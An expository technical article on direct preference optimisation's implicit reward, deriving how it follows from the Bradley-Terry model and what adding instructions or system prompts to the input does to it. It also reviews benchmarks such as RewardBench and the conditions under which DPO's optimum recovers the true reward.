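# Written prompts and the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

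## How direct preference optimisation turns comparisons into a reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model, marks one of two responses to the same request as better, and training shifts the language model towards the kind of response that was preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO does not use a separate scoring model, but comparing the trained model's probability for a response with the starting model's probability for it still gives a number that behaves like a reward. This number is usually called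 the implicit reward.

Suppose a developer has trained a model in this way and uses its implicit reward to score two responses to a question about painkillers and alcohol. The developer then adds the line "be honest and harmless" to the input and scores both responses again. The gap between the scores changes, but the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the reward has improved. The added line may have drawn out something the model learned about honesty in training, or the longer input may simply have changed every probability slightly. To find out, the developer needs a definition of the reward exact enough to show where the added line enters, and a way to check a reward against people's judgements.

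### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Given a user's request, called the query x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. It computes this probability one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a query and two responses, the preferred one y_w and the rejected one y_l.

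To get from such pairs to a reward, DPO borrows an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person picks the first of two responses depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. The model simplifies by putting all responses to a query on a single scale and treating disagreement between people as noise. But RLHF relies on the same assumption when developers fit r to the labelled pairs and use it as the reward.

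### From reward to policy, and back again

The second stage of RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. For each query, it maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the model at the start of preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that the policy produces. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, a policy can start to produce text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

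This problem has an exact solution, and the route to it is short. Write the penalty out, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into a single logarithm, with π on top and π_ref · exp(r/β) underneath. The bottom part would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. In general it doesn't, so divide it by its sum:

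Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy for the reward r is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results. Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

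Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Take logarithms of both sides, solve for the reward, and the result is

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward sum is still there, but it depends on the query alone, and the Bradley-Terry model only ever uses the difference between two rewards for one query. In that difference β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

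margin = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

Each term on the right is an implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(margin), averaged over the data set. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) puts the same step in statistical terms, as maximum likelihood: training looks for the policy whose margins make the observed labels most probable. (How much of the reward this objective determines is the subject of a theorem by Rafailov and colleagues, which matters later.)

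Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−margin). The weight is therefore larger for pairs that the current reward ranks the wrong way round, and close to zero for pairs with a large positive margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

### A worked example

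For example, a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen after drinking?" Response A explains the risk of stomach bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B says that it's fine. The labeller prefers A. The calculation below uses invented log-probabilities and β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments.

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
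|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | −48 | −56 | +8 | +0.8 |
| B (rejected) | −45 | −43 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model implicitly predicts that a person would pick A over B 73% of the time. The loss on this pair is 0.31. At the start of training it was 0.69, because the policy and the reference model were identical and every margin was zero.

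In the policy's own column, B is still about twenty (e³) times as likely as A. The implicit reward ranks A first because it measures how much training has changed each response's probability from the reference model's, rather than the probability itself. Training raised A's probability and lowered B's.

The size of the margin also depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for their summarisation task, and with that value the same four log-probabilities would give a margin of 5 and a predicted preference of 99%. The order of A and B would not change. β also affects which policy training produces, but once the two models are fixed, it only scales the margin.

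### What the reward is good for after training

Given the two models, a developer can compute an implicit reward for any response, including one that neither model wrote. The simplest use is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) split a response's implicit reward into a sum of contributions, one per token. They show that searching for likely text under a DPO-trained policy amounts to searching for high reward, once the penalty for leaving the reference model is included. A simple beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones, improved on the policy's ordinary output.

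The reward can also label new data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses per query from a DPO-trained model, used the responses with the highest and lowest rewards as a new preference pair, and ran DPO again with the previous policy as the reference model. After two rounds, scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for the model based on Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for the one based on Llama 3 8B. On this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares responses with a fixed set of reference answers, and the scores here are corrected for length. The method used no new human labels, but it subtracted a length penalty from the reward and mixed in original preference pairs, because the raw reward favours long responses and, according to Chen and colleagues, is not a perfect proxy for human preferences. The reported gains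 are for the method with both additions.

The third use is data selection, where the findings are mixed. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, computed the margin of every pair in four preference data sets and kept the pairs with the smallest margins, reasoning that these give the strongest training signal. Models trained on the selected 10% beat models trained on the full data in more than 67.5% of cases. Because Qi and colleagues rank by signed margin, they first select the pairs that the reward gets wrong, some of which may be hard cases and others mislabelled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests an active-selection scheme that narrows the candidates by uncertainty, then keeps the pairs with the largest absolute margins. It finds that random selection is hard to beat under the same labelling budget.

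### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench

All these uses need the reward to rank the better response first, so the standard check is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward scores the preferred response higher. In DPO's terms, this is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Guessing gives 50%. Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it would not change if adding the line "be honest and harmless" widened the gap between A and B from 1.0 to 3.0. It rises only when an added line flips more pairs to the right order than to the wrong one.

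The result also depends on whose labels one trusts. Older test sets record the choices of human annotators, who often disagree, so accuracy on these sets tops out at between 60 and 70%, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench*. Their benchmark for reward models, also called RewardBench, tries to avoid this problem by using pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason. Its 2,985 pairs are in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) sets good answers against clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions, and rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different request. In Safety (740), the better response is usually to refuse a dangerous or offensive request, but in 250 of the pairs the query is harmless despite containing an alarming word, and the better response is to answer it. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and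 correct mathematics with incorrect mathematics. The overall score in the 2024 paper also includes a fifth section, built from the older test sets, at half weight.

Lambert and colleagues produced most of the pairs semi-automatically and then validated them by hand. They say they lack human preference data outside specific subsets. A high score on RewardBench therefore means that a reward matches checked judgements about correctness, relevance and refusal, which are close to human preferences but not identical to them. An instruction that asks for accuracy could raise the score without making the reward a better guide to other preferences, such as the tone users like.

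RewardBench scores a DPO-trained model by comparing the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the two responses, so the result depends on the reference model but not on β or Z(x). When Lambert and colleagues ranked responses by the policy's probability alone, the DPO-trained models they compared scored 4.5 to 18 points lower. With a similar but wrong reference model, performance fell to about chance.

It is less certain whether a good score carries over to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores had become negatively correlated with RLHF results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 queries, most of them previously unused queries from real users. On all but a small subset, the reward has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score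 about 20 points lower than on the first version. Scores on *RewardBench 2* track how well a reward picks the best of several samples. They are less reliable for predicting RLHF results, which Malik and colleagues found can suffer badly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Both benchmarks are still used, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

### Query and instruction

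In every formula above, x is the query that the user wants a response to. An instruction, p, is text that describes what the response should be like, and someone other than the user may have written it. It may be a principle such as "Be honest and harmless", a system prompt (the standing text that a developer places before the conversation), a rubric with a list of criteria, or a bare request for quality such as "give the best answer you can".

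Instructions, principles and system prompts all enter the formula in the same way, though they are quite different documents to the people who write them. A language model computes the probability of each response token from all the tokens before it, so adding a written prompt p gives the model more input and changes π(y | x) to π(y | x, p). A principle can affect the reward only as part of this input. System prompts usually sit between special markers, and training can teach a model to give more weight to text there, but the markers are also tokens.

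The labeller in the example compared A and B as replies to the ibuprofen question alone, and DPO fitted the margin to that comparison. Nobody recorded which response is better when "be honest and harmless" is added to the question, and training never computed a margin on that longer input.

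## What adding an instruction does to the reward formula

After training, a developer can still compute a margin on the longer input, but what it measures depends on which probabilities are conditioned on the instruction. Researchers have tried several arrangements, and the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

### Four placements

The formulas below start from the plain log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), and omit β where it doesn't affect the result.

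The most direct change is to give the instruction to both models:

log π(y | x, p) − log π_ref(y | x, p)

Multiplying this by β gives the instructed reward. In *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compute this reward during training and use it to adjust the DPO loss. Their instruction asks for a response rated 100 out of 100 for usefulness. They assume that the instruction doesn't change which of two responses is better, which seems reasonable for a request for usefulness but would fail for "answer in one word". In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a strong model and a weak one the same instructions and examples, and use the ratio to label preference pairs.

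When both models receive the instruction, the constant in the reward becomes β log Z(x, p), which depends on the instruction p as well as the query x. It still cancels when comparing two responses to the same query under the same instruction, but not when only one response was scored with the instruction, so those two scores can't be compared directly.

Another option is to give the instruction to the policy only:

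log π(y | x, p) − log π_ref(y | x)

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) bases a training loss on this form. The added text gives information about a user, such as their background or stated preferences. The policy receives this text and a learned representation of the user, while the reference model receives only the query, so its baseline is the same for every user.

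The remaining placements need only one model. It can be compared with itself, with and without the instruction:

log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)

*ICDPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses this score with example conversations as the added text. The model with the examples serves as DPO's trained policy, and the same model without them serves as the reference. *SyRuP* (2026) uses a similar score to help a model follow system prompts. It compares next-token scores under the system prompt with those under a neutral prompt, rather than no prompt. The neutral prompt is a sensible control because almost any extra text changes the probabilities a little.

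Or the model can score the response under two opposed instructions, p₊ and p₋:

log π(y | x, p₊) − log π(y | x, p₋)

In one example from *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), p₊ is an instruction to follow strict ethical guidelines and p₋ is permission to generate any content, regardless of moral considerations. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses two fixed templates, one introducing a response with excellent reasoning and the other a response with wrong reasoning. Scores computed from one model in either of these ways are context-derived rewards. They require no preference training, but they can also be computed on a DPO-trained policy.

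### The instruction-shift identity

A little algebra connects all four. Call the change in a model's log-probability for a response, when the instruction joins the query, that model's instruction shift:

s_π(y) = log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)

s_ref(y) = log π_ref(y | x, p) − log π_ref(y | x)

Each model's instructed log-probability is therefore its plain log-probability plus its shift. Subtract the reference model's version from the policy's, multiply by β, and the result is

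β log(π(y | x, p) / π_ref(y | x, p)) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β (s_π(y) − s_ref(y))

The instructed reward equals the plain reward plus β times the difference between the two models' instruction shifts (the policy's minus the reference model's). This follows from elementary algebra, not from anything specific to DPO, so it holds for any two language models, including the strong and weak pairs in *Dr. SoW*, and requires no assumptions about people's preferences.

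To see what happens to a preference pair, write the identity for the preferred response and subtract the same identity for the rejected one:

instructed margin = plain margin + β [(s_π(y_w) − s_π(y_l)) − (s_ref(y_w) − s_ref(y_l))]

The square brackets contain everything the instruction contributes. They equal zero if preference training left the instruction's effect unchanged, because the policy's shifts then equal the reference model's, however strongly the instruction affects the two models. They also equal zero if training changed the effect by the same amount for both responses, for example by adding 3 to the policy's shift for each. Adding an instruction to both models can therefore change the ranking only if training changed the instruction's effect by different amounts for different responses. To reverse a pair that the plain reward ranks correctly, the new term must also be negative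 and larger in magnitude than the plain margin.

Yu and colleagues show that using the plain margin to adjust the DPO loss would only rescale β. If the bracketed terms were zero for every pair, their instructed margin would equal the plain margin, so using it would also only rescale β.

The other placements keep different parts of the identity. If only the policy gets the instruction, the score is the plain log-ratio plus the policy's shift, with no shift subtracted for the reference model. Comparing one model with and without the instruction gives only that model's shift. Comparing one model under two opposed instructions cancels the plain log-probability, leaving the shift under p₊ minus the shift under p₋.

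Giving the instruction to both models is therefore the only placement that removes what the reference model could already do with it. This helps isolate what preference training added. It may be a poor way to build an accurate reward, because the reference model can have learned a good deal about what "honest" and "harmless" mean in its earlier training, and the subtraction discards that knowledge along with any irrelevant effects of the longer input.

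Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, offer a way to interpret the shift itself. They study self-distillation, in which a model with extra information in its input trains the same model without it. Suppose that the probabilities with and without the added text belong to a single joint distribution over responses and added texts. Bayes' rule then gives

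log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x) = log P(p | x, y) − log P(p | x)

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the added text, which measures how much more probable the text becomes once the response is known. In Shen and colleagues' experiments the added text is feedback such as test results, but the algebra is the same for an instruction. A response gets a high score if a reader could guess from it that the instruction was there. A large shift is therefore not in itself evidence of quality, because a response can sound as if its writer was told to be honest and still be false. Shen and colleagues call the mutual information reading a modelling interpretation, since training doesn't guarantee that a language model's probabilities fit together in this way.

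### The placements in numbers

This example reuses responses A and B to the ibuprofen question, each cut to one sentence so that the numbers are smaller. It uses invented log-probabilities and leaves out β.

| Model and input | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, query only | −20 | −22 | 2 |
| Reference model, query only | −21 | −21 | 0 |
| Policy, with instruction | −18 | −24 | 6 |
| Reference model, with instruction | −20 | −22 | 2 |

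The last column is enough to work out each difference between A's score and B's:

| Placement of the instruction | Calculation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| Both models | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Policy only | 6 − 0 | 6 |
| Policy compared with itself | 6 − 2 | 4 |

The two placements both give 4 by coincidence. When the policy is compared with itself, the 4 is only the instruction's effect on the policy. When both models receive the instruction, the 4 is the plain difference of 2, plus the instruction's effect of 4 on the policy, minus its effect of 2 on the reference model. The remaining placement compares the policy under two opposed instructions. If the opposed instruction, "say whatever you like", gives the policy log-probabilities of −23 for A and −21 for B, the difference under that instruction is −2. The difference under the original instruction is 6, so the score separates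 A from B by 6 − (−2) = 8.

If the instructed reference model had instead given −19 and −23, its difference would be 4, and the instructed margin would be 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the margin without an instruction. The instruction's effect would cancel out of the margin, although it would affect the policy as much as before. The policy-only score and the policy's comparison with itself don't use the instructed reference model. They would still be 6 and 4, so neither can be used to detect the cancellation.

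An instruction that improves a model's answers can also make its reward less accurate. Suppose the instructed reference model had given log-probabilities of −17 for A and −25 for B. The difference is 8, so the instructed margin is 6 − 8 = −2. The reward now ranks B first, even though the instructed policy makes A about 400 times as probable as B. This could happen if preference training had made the policy careful by default, because an instruction to be harmless would then change the policy little but still have a large effect on the reference model.

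### Which words carry the shift

Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so is each of these scores. Write y_t for the token at position t and y_<t for the response up to that point. The instructed log-ratio is

Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, p, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, p, y_<t)]

and the policy's instruction shift is

Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, p, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)]

A developer can therefore go through a finished response and see which words the score comes from.

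In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues did this for the plain implicit reward. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and made a second version that wrongly gave the offer as 250k instead of 38k and the position as management instead of entry-level. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the erroneous words stood out, and the values of the other tokens hardly changed. They describe this as a qualitative result. Their derivation also gives a reason to be careful with single tokens, because a token's value is its own reward plus the change in the total reward expected from there on, so a word can score well for what it leads to. Those expectations cancel in the sum over the response, apart from a starting value that both responses share.

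Liu and colleagues give an example of how the instruction can affect a single word. A user writes "I hate my teacher", and the reply so far is "That is". Under the instruction to follow ethical guidelines, "not" should become more likely as the next word, while under the instruction that permits anything, "good" should become more likely. The example is hypothetical and illustrates their assumption that the log-ratio at each token equals the amount by which that token improves the response. The sum of these improvements equals the quality of the whole response minus a term that depends only on the query, which cancels when two responses to the same query are compared.

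In a self-distillation experiment, Shen and colleagues found that adding feedback shifted the tokens of a coding answer almost uniformly. Filler such as "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as highly as the choice of algorithm. When they subtracted each token's log-probability given the same feedback but an unrelated problem, words specific to the problem, such as "swap" and "contiguous", stood out, and "median", which belonged to a wrong choice of algorithm, scored negatively. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares a model that writes an answer with a reviser that is also given the whole answer and its right-or-wrong mark. Most of the gap between them falls on a small fraction of the tokens in incorrect answers, but it is spread much more evenly in correct ones.

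The shift can also go in the wrong direction. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) reports that, on competition mathematics, extra information in the input makes shortcut tokens more likely and deliberative tokens less likely, even though deliberation drives the search for a solution. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026) objects more generally that such a score measures how predictions change when the input contains more information, not how the outcome changes when a token changes. In its experiments, the 10% of tokens with the most uncertain predictions account for 57–71% of the total absolute score, and the score is least informative about reasoning quality for those same tokens. The added text in these studies is feedback or a solution, so the figures may not apply to a principle or a system prompt. The studies do show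 that it is easier to find the words where a shift occurs than to show that the shift rewards the right thing.

The sum over tokens is exact for a finished response, but it doesn't give an exact method for generating one. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing each token by its own score ignores how that choice affects the scores of later tokens. The exact correction requires a sum over all possible continuations, so they approximate it with a beam search that works in chunks of tokens.

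Length affects the sum too. If an instruction raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a response of 300 tokens would gain 3 and one of 100 tokens would gain 1. A context-derived reward would include that gap of 2 in full when comparing the responses. Tan and colleagues average over tokens rather than summing to avoid this kind of bias. When both models are given the instruction, the gap disappears if the reference model's tokens also gain 0.01. If they gain only 0.005, half the gap remains, and the longer response has an advantage of 1 that is unrelated to the instruction's meaning.

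## The argument that training has already fixed the reward

One argument against adding any instructions is that the reward is fixed once training ends. DPO fits the reward to thousands of recorded human choices. A line such as "be honest and harmless" contains no new choices, so it can't make the reward a better measure of what people prefer.

"Fixed" can mean several things here. It may mean that the trained function no longer changes, because nobody is updating the weights of the policy or the reference model. It may mean that the DPO loss has a unique optimum, so the data determine the reward. Or it may mean that this optimum is the best available estimate of human preference. The argument depends on the third meaning, but the end of training guarantees only that the function has stopped changing.

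If a developer stops training after ten steps, the reward is fixed but far from the optimum. If the developer accidentally swaps the preferred and rejected labels, training may reach a unique optimum, but the resulting reward will favour bad responses. Adding an instruction also changes the input, so the score can change even when the weights are frozen.

The argument works only if the optimum is both unique and correct. Under certain assumptions it is, and the proof begins with the DPO paper.

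### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the query. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy. Comparisons therefore cannot show which of two equivalent rewards is the true one, but DPO does not depend on which one it is.

The main theorem in the direct preference optimisation paper is that, if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this form, where Z(x) is the sum that normalises the optimal policy's probabilities.

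The table shows this for three responses, with β = 1 and invented numbers.

| Response | Reference probability | Original reward | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their sum, Z, is 2, and dividing each product by Z gives the policy's probabilities. Each implicit reward is lower than the original by log 2, or 0.69, so the differences between responses are unchanged. If every original reward were 5 higher, Z would be e⁵ times as large and the policy would be the same.

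Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one reward of this form. If there were two, they would differ by some f(x), and multiplying every probability in one reward's policy by exp(f(x)/β) would give the other's policy. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so f(x) must be zero.

The theorem guarantees that some policy has the right implicit reward, but not that a particular neural network can represent that policy or that training on a particular data set will find it.

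### When the optimum recovers the true reward

For the optimum to be right, the data must determine the reward. Take one query and two responses, and suppose that a share η of people prefer the first. With unlimited labels, the average DPO loss for a margin m is

−η log σ(m) − (1 − η) log σ(−m)

The slope of this expression is σ(m) − η, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = η, which means

m = log(η / (1 − η))

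The best margin for a pair of responses is the log-odds of the preference. If 73% of people prefer the first response, the best margin is about 1. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the log-odds also equal the difference between the two true rewards, so the margin recovers that difference exactly. The data needn't include every pair, as long as the comparisons link all the responses, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

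The optimum recovers every difference in reward if the data are unlimited, the comparisons link every response, the model can represent any policy, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. This optimum is also unique because the probabilities must sum to one.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ranking accuracy on unlimited data, meaning the share of human choices that an implicit reward predicts correctly. If people split 73 to 27 over a pair, no method that sees only the query and the two responses can predict more than 73% of their choices. Predicting the majority's choice on every pair gives the highest possible accuracy, and a margin equal to the log-odds always predicts that choice. Under the assumptions above, DPO's optimum therefore already has the highest possible accuracy, and adding a fixed instruction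 can't raise it.

Training that falls a little short of the optimum leaves only a little to gain. Wills and colleagues apply a standard result from the theory of classification:

highest possible accuracy − actual accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

The excess loss is the amount by which the average loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach. If it is 0.005, the accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the highest achievable. In practice, however, nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real data set. The bound also applies only to queries and responses like those in training.

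### The same instruction on every query

A developer might try to avoid this conclusion by adding the instruction before training rather than after. Suppose that "be honest and harmless" appears at the start of every query, in both training and testing, and the labels stay the same. The same share of people still prefers the first response in each pair, so the optimal reward difference between the two responses is also unchanged.

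An instruction can change the policy without changing the implicit reward. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the odds are 4 to 1, and let β = 1. Without the instruction, the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, so the optimal policy makes A four times as likely as B. With the instruction, the reference model makes A three times as likely as B, so the optimal policy makes it twelve times as likely. The instructed policy gives the preferred answer more often, but the implicit reward difference between A and B is log 4 for both policies. Better answers after adding a prompt are therefore not evidence of a better reward.

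This result assumes that the labels are unchanged. If annotators had seen the instruction and judged the responses by it, some shares could have changed, and so could the best margins. The result also applies only to the optimum. With limited data, the instruction gives training a different starting point, and the resulting reward may be more or less accurate on new queries.

### Feeding the reward back into the loss

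Yu and colleagues reach a related no-gain result by a different route. They wanted training to demand a larger margin when one response is much better than the other, so they subtracted an estimate of the quality gap from the margin inside the DPO loss. The obvious estimate is the model's own plain margin, m, multiplied by a constant λ. But this gives

−log σ(m − λm) = −log σ((1 − λ)m)

The margin m is β times a difference in log-ratios, so the new loss is the ordinary DPO loss with β replaced by (1 − λ)β. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, it is the DPO loss with β = 0.05. For a pair on which people split 73 to 27, the optimal difference in log-ratios would rise from 10 to 20, and the policy would move further from the reference model. The reward margin, calculated with the β used in each case, would be 1 both times (0.1 × 10 and 0.05 × 20).

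In their actual algorithm, Yu and colleagues hold the subtracted term constant when they compute the gradient. This hardly changes the result. With λm held constant, the gradient for a pair is

−σ(−(1 − λ)m) · ∇m

while ordinary DPO with (1 − λ)β has the gradient

−(1 − λ) · σ(−(1 − λ)m) · ∇m

For λ below 1, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ by the constant factor 1 − λ, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

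The equivalence fails at λ = 1. If the subtracted term is differentiated too, the loss is always log 2 and the model learns nothing. If the term is held constant, every pair has a weight of ½ however large its margin, so training keeps widening the margin. This is close to the unweighted objective under which Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate.

The β-rescaling result shows that a model's plain reward adds no information when it is put back into the loss that produced it. An instructed margin can avoid this result only if it changes the relative sizes of the margins across pairs. If it were 1.5 times the plain margin for every pair, for example, subtracting it would again only rescale β. Even if the relative sizes do change, the algebra does not show that the change is an improvement.

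### Too few comparisons

The optimum rests on strong assumptions, and real preference data violate all of them to some degree. Whether an instruction could help depends on which assumption fails.

Most data sets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses and often only one label per pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much freedom this leaves, using an example with three possible responses and a single labelled pair, in which the first response beats the second. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of these two, and it is lowest whenever the second has probability zero, however the rest of the probability is distributed. One policy that minimises the loss gives 10% to the preferred response and 90% to the third, which nobody judged.

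In that example the reference model gives the third response zero probability, which the theorem by Rafailov and colleagues excludes. But the freedom doesn't depend on this, because the same policies would minimise the loss if the reference model gave that response a probability of 10%.

Xu, Fu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight queries and eight responses, where the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. A separately trained reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, so the problem isn't unique to implicit rewards.

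The DPO loss alone doesn't hold the policy near the reference model on responses outside the data set. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers every response the policy could produce. But *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data set. During DPO training, the preferred and rejected responses often both lose probability, which must go to responses outside the pair. Some of those responses gain implicit reward even though no one has compared them.

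Training does restrain the policy to some extent in practice. When Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B with larger values of β, the policy stayed closer to the reference model, even on responses the policy generated itself. The loss doesn't require this, so the cause must be something about how the network generalises.

An instruction could supply the missing information. A model may have learned from ordinary text what a careful medical answer looks like, and that knowledge might separate two responses when the comparisons don't determine which is better. But the instructed reward would subtract much of that knowledge. And if the training pairs don't distinguish between two rewards, they can't show which instruction selects the better one either, so the developer needs new labels.

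### Labels without percentages

Even when a pair has a label, the developer can't tell from a single choice whether 55% or 99% of people would agree. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out that DPO-based methods treat preferences as deterministic, although human judgements vary and can change with time and context.

If every recorded label for a pair agrees, η is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.002 at a margin of 6, so no finite margin minimises it. The final margin then depends on when training stopped and on what the network could fit. No positive β prevents this, because the loss on such a pair approaches zero only as the rejected response's share of the pair's probability approaches zero.

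Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a finite target. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

(difference in log-ratios − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target difference is 5, which corresponds to an implicit reward margin of 0.5, so unanimous labels no longer send the margin to infinity. If people split 73 to 27, the majority's labels set a target of 5 and the minority's set a target of −5, so the best difference is the weighted average, 0.46 × 5, or 2.3.

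Even when the loss has a finite optimum, the resulting policy can be poor. Hu and colleagues consider a reference model that is already ideal on some queries and poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if minimising the DPO or IPO loss improves the policy where the reference model was poor, it must make the policy worse where the reference model was ideal. On almost any data, both losses push the policy away from the reference model, even where it needs no correction.

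An instruction may stretch or shrink the margins, but it can't restore the missing percentages, because it contains no record of how many people would have disagreed. This matters less for ranking accuracy, since an oversized margin can still have the right sign. A developer who wants the margins to predict how people will split can address the problem more directly by asking several people to judge some of the same pairs.

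### A network that can't express the reward

The proof that DPO recovers the true reward assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, as if each response had its own adjustable entry in a table. A neural network has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the closest reward the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, DPO finds it. Otherwise, the reward it finds can change with the mix of pairs, even when each pair has unlimited labels and people follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

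Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single adjustable number, θ. Raising θ makes B more likely and A less likely by the same factor, relative to C. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. People prefer B 73% of the time, so training raises θ until B's implicit reward is about 1 higher than C's. This also lowers A's implicit reward to about 1 below C's.

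A, the best response, now ranks last. The trained model predicts that people will choose A over B 12% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. The policy's average true reward is also lower than before training. If most of the comparisons had been between A and B, θ would have moved the other way and A would have ranked first.

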